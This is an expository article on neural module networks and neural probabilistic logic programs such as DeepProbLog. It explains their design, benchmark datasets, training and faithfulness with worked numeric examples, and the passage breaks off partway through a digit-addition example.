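# Neural module networks and probabilistic logic programs: do they make neural reasoning compositional and inspectable?

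## What are these two approaches, and what problem do they address?

Neural module networks and neural probabilistic logic programs are two designs for machine-learning systems that answer a question through steps a person can read. For example, answering "Is there a red shape above a circle?" about a picture of a few coloured shapes requires finding the red shapes and the circles, looking at the area above each circle, and checking whether anything red is there. Many systems can produce the answer, but these two designs are for people who also want to see the steps.

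An end-to-end network, a single neural network that learns to map inputs to answers with no prescribed intermediate steps, does not show them. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe the typical construction in *Visual Question Answering*. One component turns the picture into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for the question, a third merges the two vectors, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry, and a decoder turns the result into an answer, such as "yes". Anyone can print out the vectors, but no entry is designed to stand for "circle" or "above", and when the answer is wrong, the user cannot tell whether the network missed a circle or ignored the word "above".

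A system that works in steps would give the user intermediate results to check. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) answer the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" with a chain of attention maps. An attention map is a grid of weights over the image that shows which regions a small network has selected. One map picks out the red shapes and another the circles. The next step shifts the circle map upward, another keeps only the regions that the two maps share, and the last tests whether anything is left. If the circle map is blank, the system failed to recognise the circles, and if the map moved sideways instead of upward, it misapplied "above".

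In a probabilistic logic program, a programmer would instead handwrite a rule for answering the same question. The answer is yes if some object is red, another is a circle, and the first is above the second. Neural networks supply only the basic facts, each with a probability, such as 0.95 that object 3 is a circle. The program then uses logic and arithmetic to compute the probability that the answer is yes.

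### Where the two families come from

Module networks join two lines of research. The older is semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a logical expression that a computer can evaluate against a database. Some early systems for answering questions about images did this, using fixed logical inference over a description of the scene. The other is visual question answering, the task of answering a free-form question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) provided a large collection of examples. Neural systems for the task encoded the whole question at once and ignored its grammar. Andreas and colleagues kept the parser without the logic, and describe their method as compositional but "crucially not logical". The grammar of each question determines which small networks to connect, and the networks pass attention maps to each other instead of truth values.

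Probabilistic logic programs descend from Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. A user runs a program by asking what follows from them. Prolog too began with questions in ordinary language. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) traces it to Alain Colmerauer, who was working on analyzing French and wanted people and machines to be able to communicate in logic. In the summer of 1971 he invited the logician Robert Kowalski to Marseille, and by 1972 the two had found that a proof procedure could run logical rules as a program if the rules were written in a certain way.

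Plain Prolog treats every fact as certain, which works better for family trees than for noisy data. *ProbLog* (De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, 2007) gave each clause of a program a probability and used the language to look for links in biological networks. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues, 2010) describes a version that attaches the probabilities to facts, each of which is true or false independently of the others. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) added the neural predicate, whose probabilities a neural network computes from raw input such as a photograph. The paper calls module networks "similar in spirit" to DeepProbLog. It says the difference is that module networks connect their neural networks according to the linguistic structure of the question, while DeepProbLog connects them through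 a logic program.

### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement about these systems is about what a few words promise, so the words need care.

A system is *compositional* if it builds its answer to a question out of reusable parts. Andreas and colleagues point out that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?", so the part that finds the dog for the first question should also work for the second. A system is *inspectable* if a person can read its intermediate results and check each one against the input, for instance to see whether the map for "circle" highlights a triangle instead. An inspectable system can still mislead, because its intermediate results can be readable but wrong.

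A *module* is a small neural network with fixed input and output types that is meant to perform one step, such as finding dogs. A *layout*, which many papers call the program, is the arrangement of modules for one question. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives a layout for the sentence "All the dogs are black" whose steps are to find and count the dogs, pick out and count the black ones, and test whether the two counts are equal.

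In logic programs, the counterpart to a module's output is a *concept*, a named intermediate quantity that a network predicts and the rules then use. For example, "red light" is a concept in a driving program, and the digit in a picture is a concept in an arithmetic program. The network that predicts concepts from raw input is called the concept extractor.

Both families usually learn under *label supervision*, which means training only on final answers, with no labels for the steps or concepts in between. For example, a system might see images of a 3 and a 5 with the single label 8, but no label for either digit. Papers often call this end-to-end training, but the term describes where the training signal comes from. A module network trained this way is still not an end-to-end network in the sense above.

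Label supervision saves a great deal of annotation, but it also creates the main difficulty, which is that training determines how a module behaves, whatever name the designer gives it. Andreas and colleagues say that the name "cat" is a notational convenience and that nothing sets the module up in advance to recognise cats rather than couches. The module is supposed to specialise because it is used in many different questions, and only one behaviour fits all the answers.

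*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. They apply the same standard to models described as "inherently interpretable" by design, which includes both families here, so that description needs to be checked like any other claim.

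Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which a module network judges the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture where one dog is not black. The network correctly answers "false", but its module for finding dogs misses one of them, though anyone reading the layout would expect it to find them all. According to them, two steps, finding and filtering, have been combined in that one module.

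Calling this a failure of faithfulness is disputable. Subramanian and colleagues judge modules by comparing their outputs with what human annotators marked as correct, while Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because they measure what people expect of a model. The objection seems weaker against module networks than against most explanations, because a module's name indicates what it should output. Whether the output of a module named "find dogs" contains all the dogs is a fact about the picture. However, comparing outputs with annotations cannot show whether the later steps used them in the way the layout suggests.

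*Systematic generalisation* is the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each appeared in training, which Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, describe as combining "known parts into novel meaning". Ordinary tests are less demanding because their questions resemble the training questions. In an example from Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, anyone who knows "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" should understand "jump twice". Likewise, a person can say whether there is a violin under the car even if they have never met that question before.

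### The test tasks

Most of the evidence comes from seven tasks. They differ in how much information they provide about the correct intermediate steps, which limits what researchers can conclude from experiments on each one.

The red shape and the circle come from SHAPES, a dataset Andreas and colleagues built to test their first module networks. It has 244 different yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, and 15,616 images. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a similar but far larger dataset, with 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and about a million machine-generated questions such as "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" Every question comes with a program of elementary operations that yields the answer, and every image comes with the true positions and attributes of its objects, so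 a researcher can look up what each step should have produced.

The worry behind CLEVR was that a system might seem to reason while only picking up on cues, like Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching. Johnson and colleagues evened out the answers within each family of questions so that a system could gain little by guessing from the wording. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes a variant called CoGenT that pairs shapes with one set of colours in training and a different set in testing, which tests systematic generalisation directly.

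The VQA dataset of Agrawal and colleagues is much less tidy. It contains 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. Crowd workers wrote the questions, such as "What is the mustache made of?", and were told to stump an imaginary smart robot. Each question has answers from ten people but no program.

The task in NLVR2, introduced by Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, for example that the left image contains twice as many dogs as the right. Its 107,292 examples reuse each sentence with several pairs, true of some and false of others, so the wording alone does not reveal the answer. DROP, introduced by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), contains 96,567 questions on Wikipedia passages, many of them about American football or history. The questions require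 counting, sorting or arithmetic, as in "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" Subramanian and colleagues later had people mark the correct intermediate outputs for 536 examples from NLVR2 and 215 from DROP.

Research on logic programs has its own standard exercise, MNIST addition, which Manhaeve and colleagues used to introduce DeepProbLog. The system gets two images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and has to give their sum. The sum is the only label used in training. The program already contains the rule for adding, so the system only has to learn which digit each image shows. MNIST also records the true digits, so an experimenter can hold them back during training and use them afterwards to check the concepts the system learned.

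The driving task has higher stakes. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset of 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Crowd workers marked the clips with four kinds of action, such as stopping or turning left, and 21 possible explanations, such as a green traffic light. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and one label, whether the car may proceed.

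The explanation labels in BDD-OIA do not always match the images. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" with no traffic light in view. The light may have been visible a few seconds earlier, since the annotators worked from whole clips and later studies often keep only the last frame. Either way, a network that predicts concepts correctly from that frame would be marked wrong on this label.

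### What has to be found out

Whether the visible steps are worth having depends partly on how much they reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues raise the general concern that intermediate decisions can only lose information, so a system free to use everything in the image is in theory the best predictor. This depends on having enough data and a large enough network, however, and a layout or a rule gives the system knowledge that it would otherwise have to learn from examples. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each task.

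This structure should help a system generalise. A system with one part for "violin" and another for "under" could answer the question about the car without having seen that combination. But this works only if training has produced parts that work the same way in new combinations, and dividing a network into sub-networks does not guarantee that.

A system can score well on the other two counts and still display false steps. Marconato and colleagues imagine a car that must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light every time a pedestrian appears, the car will still stop exactly when it should, but when there is a pedestrian and the light is green, the network will give a false reason for stopping. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, still regard systems that join neural networks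 to explicit rules as typically interpretable by design, provided that the reasoning stays of bounded complexity and that the symbols have the same meaning in the network and the rules. The second condition is harder to check, because a trained network can violate it and still answer every test question correctly.

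## How does a neural module network answer a question?

In the 2015 system of Andreas and colleagues, a grammatical parser first turns the question into a layout of modules. The system then connects those modules into a single neural network and runs it on the image. For the next question, it assembles a different network from the same set of modules.

### The five module types

Each module has one of five types and an instance, usually a word. For example, attend[red] and attend[circle] have the same type but different weights. Modules pass attention maps to each other, and the last one produces a label, which gives a probability for each possible answer. Some modules also take the image as a grid of features, which are numbers that another network computes for each region.

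| Module | Input | Output | Intended job |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention map | find what the word names, such as dogs |
| re-attend | attention map | attention map | move the attention, for instance upward for "above" |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | merge the maps, for instance keep only their overlap for "and" |
| classify | image and attention map | label | name a property of the selected region, such as its colour |
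| measure | attention map | label | check whether anything is selected, or count it |

The attend module compares the features of each image region with a list of weights for its word and produces a map with high values where the two match. The re-attend module is a small two-layer network that turns one map into another without receiving the image. Any cell of the new map can depend on any cell of the old one. To answer "What color is his tie?", the classify module averages the image features, giving most weight to the regions where attend[tie] produced high values, and predicts a colour from that average.

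The values in a map do not have to add up to one. If they did, attend[circle] would have to spread a full unit of attention over a picture with no circles in it, and measure could not easily distinguish that picture from one with a circle.

### From the sentence to the layout

The parser marks the grammatical relations in the question. The system keeps the relations near the question word, drops words such as "the", and reduces the rest to their base forms. A question about the colour of a truck becomes color(truck), and one about a circle beside a square becomes is(circle, next-to(square)).

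Fixed rules then assign the modules. Every innermost word becomes an attend module. A word in the middle becomes re-attend if it has one input and combine if it has two. The outermost word becomes measure for a yes-or-no question and classify for any other. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout, which runs from the inside out, is:

```
measure[is]( combine[and]( attend[red], re-attend[above]( attend[circle] ) ) )
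```

On the photographs of the VQA dataset, 1,995 module instances formed 66,549 different layouts. None had more than four modules or used re-attend, because simple layouts worked best on this dataset. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and estimated that the parser handled 80 to 90 percent of questions about simple properties correctly, but it did worse on complicated ones. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), which omits the work day.

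### A worked example

Take a picture with nine cells. It has a blue triangle at the top left, a red square at the top centre, a green circle in the middle and a red triangle at the bottom right. The other cells are empty. With invented values, the four maps might look like this:

```
attend[red]     attend[circle]   re-attend[above]   combine[and]
0.1 0.9 0.0     0.1 0.2 0.0      0.0 0.9 0.0        0.00 0.81 0.00
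0.0 0.1 0.0     0.0 0.9 0.0      0.0 0.0 0.1        0.00 0.00 0.00
0.0 0.0 0.8     0.0 0.0 0.1      0.0 0.0 0.0        0.00 0.00 0.00
```

The attend[red] module gives high values to the red square and the red triangle, and attend[circle] gives one to the green circle. The re-attend[above] module moves the circle map up by one row, so that its high value now marks the cell above the circle. (A real re-attend module has no rule for moving things up and has to learn to do so.)

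The last two steps of the example use formulas from *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) because they are simpler than the learned modules of 2015. The "and" module multiplies the two maps cell by cell. The red square is in the cell above the circle, so its cell gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The red triangle has no circle beneath it, so its cell gets 0.8 × 0 = 0.

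Their existence test uses only the largest value in the map, which it converts into scores for "yes" and "no" with learned constants. Suppose the score for "yes" is 8 times the largest value minus 4, and the score for "no" is always 0. The score for "yes" is then 8 × 0.81 − 4 = 2.48, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.48), or about 0.92. If the shape in the middle were a green square and attend[circle] gave it only 0.1, the largest product would be 0.09 and the probability of "yes" would fall to about 0.04.

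### What training on answers does to the modules

Training on answers alone adjusts the weights of all the modules together to make the correct answers as probable as possible.

Suppose that early in training, attend[circle] has not yet learned to recognise circles and gives the green circle a value of only 0.1. The network then gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 0.04. Training works backwards from this error. The top centre cell holds the product of a red value of 0.9 and a circle value of 0.1, so a small increase in the circle value raises the product nine times as much as the same increase in the red value. Most of the correction therefore goes to the circle branch of the network, where the mistake was.

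However, that branch contains two modules. The correction could train attend[circle] to recognise the circle, or re-attend[above] to move some other part of the map into the top centre cell. A single example cannot determine which is learned, but other questions that use attend[circle] can. "What color is the shape right of a circle?" combines it with a different neighbour, so a version of attend[circle] that works only with "above" will give wrong answers. Training therefore puts little pressure on a module to specialise if it always appears beside the same neighbours.

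### The second network that reads the question

Andreas and colleagues added an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to the module network. The LSTM reads the whole question and predicts an answer without using the layout, and both networks contribute to the final answer.

The model also reads the question with an LSTM, for two reasons. First, the parser discards grammar that can affect the answer. For example, "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become what(fly), but the right answers are "kite" and "kites". Second, the LSTM can learn which answers are likely from the question alone. If the image is poor, "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear, but "green" is not.

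The system merges the two predictions with a geometric average, whose weights depend on the question and the image. Suppose the modules give "green" 0.6 and "brown" 0.4 for a blurred bear, while the LSTM gives "green" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. With equal weights, "green" gets √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 and "brown" gets √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. After rescaling, "brown" wins with about 0.71, although a person who inspected only the modules would have expected "green".

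The LSTM therefore lets information reach the answer without appearing in the displayed steps. On VQA, accuracy fell from 54.8 to 42.7 percent without it. In the 2016 version, Andreas and colleagues merged the LSTM and the modules more closely by adding a layer that combines the encoded question with the last module's output. Only this layer produces probabilities for the answers, so a person can no longer read a prediction from the last module itself.

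### Learning the layout

The 2016 paper also took a first step towards learning layouts. The parser still proposed a few candidates, but a small network scored them and the system picked one at random, with higher-scoring layouts more likely to be chosen. This choice is hard to train in the ordinary way, by making small changes to weights and following their effect on the answer, because a layout either contains a module or does not. The paper therefore used reinforcement learning, which tries a choice and makes it more or less likely depending on the result. The reward was the log-probability that the assembled network gave to the correct answer.

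Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, removed the parser from the finished system. Their model, N2NMN, generates the layout with a layout policy made of two LSTMs. One reads the question, and the other outputs a list of modules, each placed after the modules that supply its inputs. The paper uses the names `find` for `attend`, `relocate` for `re-attend`, and `exist` for the yes-or-no form of `measure`. For the question about the red shape, the list would be `find`, `find`, `relocate`, `and`, `exist`.

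For each module, the policy also assigns a weight to every word in the question, and the module receives the weighted sum of the word vectors. The same find module can therefore handle both "red" and "circle", which needed separate modules in the 2015 design.

These word weights can show that a module uses information its name doesn't mention. In one CLEVR question, a find module that was supposed to locate a metallic red thing also put weight on the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that, because the next step would look to the right of the object, the module could concentrate on the left half of the image. This may well help the network answer the question, but it would make "find the metallic red thing" an incomplete description of the step.

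N2NMN learns by sampling one layout l for a question q, running it and measuring the loss L, which is high when the correct answer gets a low probability. The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is approximately:

```
(L − b) · ∇ log p(l | q)  +  ∇L
```

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The part on the right improves the modules. The part on the left improves the policy by comparing the loss with b, a running average of recent losses. This makes a layout more probable if its loss is below b and less probable if its loss is above b.

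Learning to choose layouts from scratch is hard because even a good layout gives wrong answers while its modules are untrained. Hu and colleagues therefore begin with expert layouts supplied as training data. For CLEVR, they derive these from the programs that come with the questions, using hand-written rules. The layout policy first learns to imitate the expert layouts while the modules learn to answer with them. The expert layouts are then dropped, and the policy searches for better layouts using reinforcement learning. In one case, it corrected a wrong answer by inserting a filter module that removed attention from an empty part of the image before a comparison. The full procedure reached 83.7 percent accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 69.0 percent without expert layouts.

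Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues published a similar system at about the same time in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017). A program generator writes the layout, starting from the outermost operation, and an execution engine builds the network and runs it. The modules are quite different from N2NMN's. All modules with one input share one internal design, and all modules with two inputs share another. The engine passes 128 numbers between modules for each cell of a 14 × 14 image grid, whereas an attention map would have one number per cell.

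This makes it easy to add an operation, since any module can connect to any other and nobody has to design a formula for the new one. But a person can see which region an attention map selects, and cannot see this from 25,088 numbers. To find out which regions mattered, Johnson and colleagues had to calculate how strongly each one affected the answer scores. Two systems can therefore both have readable layouts while only one has readable intermediate results.

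Their training also starts with some correct programs, because otherwise the generator would have to write programs before the modules had learned to carry out the functions in them. They first train the generator on a small set of correct programs, in some experiments 9,000 or 18,000 of the roughly 700,000 available. They then fix the generator and train the modules on its output, and finally train both together by reinforcement learning.

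### Soft layouts and a stack

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) introduces Stack-NMN, a model designed to work without expert layouts. At every step it runs all the modules, rather than choosing one, and averages their results with weights that a controller network computes from the question. A small change in these weights causes a small change in the answer, so ordinary training works without reinforcement learning.

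The modules still need a place to keep their maps. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" requires the system to hold on to the red map while it deals with the circle. Stack-NMN uses a stack, a memory in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. With all the weight on one module at each step, the question would run as follows:

1. Find puts the red map on the stack.
2. Find puts the circle map on top of it.
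3. Transform takes the circle map off, moves it upward and puts the result back.
4. And takes off both maps and puts back their overlap.
5. Answer takes off the overlap and produces scores for the possible answers.

If steps are left over, the controller can fill them with NoOp, a module that does nothing.

To make the stack trainable, Hu and colleagues describe its top with a pointer p, a list with a value near 1 for the top slot and values near 0 for the others. If A_i is the map in slot i and z is the map that goes in or comes out, the two operations are:

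```
push:  p ← p moved up one slot,   then   A_i ← A_i · (1 − p_i) + z · p_i
pop:   z ← Σ_i A_i · p_i,         then   p ← p moved down one slot
```

A push overwrites the slot that the pointer marks and leaves the rest alone. At step t every module m runs on its own copy of the stack, which gives a new set of maps A_m and a new pointer p_m. The system averages them using the controller's weights w_m, which add up to one:

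```
A(t+1) = Σ_m w_m(t) · A_m(t)
p(t+1) = softmax( Σ_m w_m(t) · p_m(t) )
```

The softmax is there to push the pointer back towards a single slot. (An ordinary softmax would flatten values between 0 and 1, so the sharpening presumably depends on a scaling factor that the equation omits.) Two modules can produce answer scores y: Answer, which uses one map, and Compare, which uses two. The final scores add up their output over all the steps:

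```
y = Σ_t [ w_Answer(t) · y_Answer(t) + w_Compare(t) · y_Compare(t) ]
```

Averaging could easily make the steps unreadable. If the controller gave Transform a weight of 0.7 and NoOp 0.3 in step 3 of the worked example, the top centre cell would get 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and the middle cell 0.7 × 0.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The result would blend "above the circle" with "the circle", and neither description would fit it. Such blends seem to be rare in practice. After training without expert layouts, the average spread of the weights corresponded to putting more than 98 percent of the weight on a single module, and with expert layouts to more than 99.99 percent.

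N2NMN gives a module a weighted sum of the vectors of individual words. Stack-NMN instead uses a weighted sum of the states of an LSTM that processes the question in both directions, and each state can carry information about the rest of the sentence. A Stack-NMN module may therefore receive information about "red" or "above" even when the display shows all the weight on "circle".

### Modules for text

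Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, applied the design to the passages of the DROP dataset. In place of image regions, their modules attend to words. To answer "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", the system runs:

```
relocate( find-max-num( filter( find() ) ) )
```

The find module selects the mentions of field goals in the passage, and filter keeps those in the second quarter. Then find-max-num selects the one with the largest number attached to it, and relocate selects the person who kicked that field goal. Other modules count, compare two numbers or dates, and compute the years between two dates. Each module accepts only certain types of input, and the parser uses this to rule out meaningless programs, such as one that passes a date to a module for numbers.

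The modules work with probabilities because ordinary code for finding the largest number would give a single definite result, which would make training difficult. Suppose find-num has assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the numbers 2, 3 and 4. Gupta and colleagues compute the probability that each number would be the largest of three drawn from this distribution. For 4 the probability is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, for 3 it is 0.8³ − 0.5³ = 0.387, and for 2 it is 0.5³ = 0.125. This shifts probability towards the largest number but leaves some on the others, so a later error can still be used to correct the earlier steps.

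The modules learned badly when trained only on answers. For example, the training answer to "How many yards was the shortest goal?" gives only the length of the shortest goal, so find-num can do well by picking out that number and ignoring the other goals. The step that finds the minimum then has nothing to do. Early versions of the modules also often connected an event to a number far away in the passage. Gupta and colleagues added a training penalty for connecting an event to numbers, dates or names more than ten words away. They also used simple patterns to generate approximate programs for 10 percent of the training questions and approximate module outputs for 5 percent.

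"Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text" restricted the system to about 21,800 DROP questions that its modules could in principle answer. Training it on questions that needed other operations altered the existing modules to fit those questions and made them worse at their intended operations. How accurately a label such as "find" describes a module therefore depends on how well the set of modules matches the training questions.

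New modules let the networks answer more kinds of questions. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* added addition and subtraction, and *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (2022) extended the arithmetic to three numbers. But the first paper also added extract-answer, a module that picks the answer from the passage with no intermediate steps. Gupta and colleagues had warned against modules of this kind. Before any module runs, a language model called BERT encodes the question and the passage together, and a module that answers directly makes it more likely that the reasoning will happen inside BERT, where nobody can see it. The system may then stop using the readable modules even for questions they could handle.

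### Fixed programs over a predicted scene

All these systems learn at least some of what their modules do. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, used modules with no learned parts. Their system, NS-VQA, uses neural networks to turn the image into a table of objects and the question into a program. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table.

For the nine-cell picture, the table would have four rows, each with the shape, colour and position of an object. The program would select the circles, collect the objects above them, keep the red ones and check whether any remain. The actual system was built for CLEVR scenes and has operations for left, right, front and behind, so someone would have to write an operation for "above". Training cannot change what these operations do. The counting function returns the length of a list, and "keep the red ones" returns the rows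 whose colour entry is "red".

An error must then come from the table or from the program, and a person can check both. The networks can still get the table's entries wrong. These entries are concepts in the sense used for logic programs. Yi and colleagues train the image networks on 4,000 generated scenes with the correct outline, shape, colour, material, size and position of every object, rather than relying on label supervision. Such detailed annotations are easy to produce for computer-rendered cubes but much harder to produce for photographs. The question parser requires less supervision. It starts from as few as 270 correct programs and continues with reinforcement learning on answers.

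The fixed code also handles uncertainty differently. A module network might give a half-hidden circle an attention value of 0.4, and the circle can still contribute to the answer. NS-VQA discards any object with a detection score below 0.9, so the program runs as if that object did not exist. If the parser produces a program whose steps do not fit together, the system picks a possible answer at random.

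*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) describes a compromise in which the operations are fixed, as in NS-VQA, but work on probabilities. The system represents a set of objects as a list with one number per object, such as 0.9 for an object that very probably belongs to the set. Uncertainty about an object therefore carries through to the answer, and the system can learn its concepts from questions and answers without a table of correct attributes. This brings back the problem that the table had solved, because only the answers now determine what "red" means.

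Later systems still separate perception from the program. In ViperGPT and VisProg, a language model writes the program and ready-made vision models carry out the steps. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) counts both as recent module networks. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes systems that use logical rules instead of Python code. Neural networks translate the picture and the question into facts, and a solver derives the answer from those facts, using the same rules for every question.

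## How does a probabilistic logic program use a neural network's outputs?

ProbLog and DeepProbLog use Prolog's notation, in which `burglary.` is a fact and `alarm :- burglary.` is the rule that the alarm goes off if there is a burglary. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and names that begin with a capital letter are variables. The rule `calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).` means that any person X calls if the alarm goes off and X hears it. If the program contains these two rules and the facts `burglary` and `hears_alarm(mary)`, the query `calls(mary)` succeeds, which means that Mary calls. Anything that does not follow from the program counts as false.

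ProbLog attaches probabilities to the facts. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in an extended version of the DeepProbLog paper, explain the language with this program:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.4::hears_alarm(john).
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).

calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

### Possible worlds

Each of the four facts is true or false independently of the others, so there are 16 combinations. A possible world is one combination plus everything the rules derive from it. For example, in one world there is a burglary and no earthquake, and Mary would hear the alarm but John would not. The rules add `alarm` and `calls(mary)` to this world. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the four choices, 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

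The probability of a query q is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds where q is true. If F is the set of facts that are true, w_F is the resulting world, and p_f is the probability of fact f, then:

```
P(q) = Σ over all F with q in w_F  of   Π_{f in F} p_f · Π_{f not in F} (1 − p_f)
```

John's hearing makes no difference to whether Mary calls, so only the other three facts matter for the query `calls(mary)`. Mary calls in three of their eight combinations:

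| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears the alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

The total is 0.14, which we can also get more quickly. The alarm stays silent only if there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so Mary calls with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.14.

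Adding the probabilities of the different proofs would give the wrong answer. Mary's call has one proof from a burglary, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and one from an earthquake, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Their sum, 0.15, is 0.01 too high because it counts the world with both a burglary and an earthquake twice.

Independent facts can still describe events that depend on each other, because rules can connect those events. Mary's call and John's call both require the alarm, so a call from one makes a call from the other more likely. ProbLog also has a shorthand, the annotated disjunction, for choosing exactly one of several values. The line `0.4::earthquake(none); 0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).` gives an earthquake one of three strengths. A programmer could express the same thing with independent facts and extra rules.

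### From the query to a number

Listing all the worlds is hopeless for larger programs, since every additional fact doubles their number. ProbLog instead takes four steps:

1. **Grounding.** ProbLog works backwards from the query, keeps only the facts and rules that bear on it, and fills in the variables. For `calls(mary)`, it replaces X with `mary` and drops the fact about John.
2. **Rewriting as a formula.** The remaining program becomes a logical formula: Mary calls exactly when `hears_alarm(mary) ∧ (burglary ∨ earthquake)` is true.
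3. **Compiling to a circuit.** Knowledge compilation turns the formula into a circuit that a computer can evaluate quickly. The alternatives under each "or" must exclude each other, so that adding them counts no world twice. For example, "earthquake or burglary" can become "earthquake, or burglary without an earthquake".
4. **Evaluating bottom-up.** ProbLog puts the probabilities of the facts at the bottom of the circuit, multiplies at each "and", and adds at each "or". In the example, the alarm gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the call gets 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14.

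Compilation can be slow for large programs, but the circuit stays valid when only the probabilities change. Training can therefore reuse the same circuit while changing the probabilities thousands of times. To add two digits, Manhaeve and colleagues needed only 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18.

### The neural predicate

DeepProbLog keeps all of this and changes only where some of the probabilities come from. The whole program for MNIST addition has two lines:

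```
nn(m_digit, [Image], Digit, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, Digit).
addition(Image1, Image2, Sum) :- digit(Image1, D1), digit(Image2, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The first line declares the neural predicate `digit`. The neural network `m_digit` takes an image and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to one. DeepProbLog treats these probabilities as an annotated disjunction, so each image shows exactly one digit in every possible world. The second line is an ordinary rule for adding the two digits.

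DeepProbLog adds one step to inference. After grounding, it runs the network on the images in the query and inserts the network's outputs as probabilities. It then continues with the formula and the circuit as before.

The original DeepProbLog paper describes the network and the logic as black boxes to each other. The logic receives only the network's output probabilities, so a programmer can replace one image classifier with another without changing the rules. The network receives only a training signal about its outputs.

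Neural predicates are less flexible than plain Prolog relations, which can often run in several directions. For instance, a Prolog program about the sizes of animals can find which animals are bigger than a dog and which are smaller than a donkey. Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, point out that a neural predicate runs only from image to digit. Given an image of a 3 and asked for a second image that would make the sum 7, DeepProbLog can work out that the missing digit is 4 but cannot produce an image of it. Their system learns a prototype for each digit, from which it can generate new images.

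### Adding two digits

Suppose the network gives image A a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8. It gives image B a probability of 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 0. The other digits have probability zero here to keep the arithmetic short, but a real network would give each a small positive value.

The query `addition(A,B,8)` asks for the probability that the two digits add up to 8. Nine pairs of digits do, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0, but only two of them have a positive probability here:

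```
addition(A,B,8) :- digit(A,3), digit(B,5).      0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
addition(A,B,8) :- digit(A,8), digit(B,0).      0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
```

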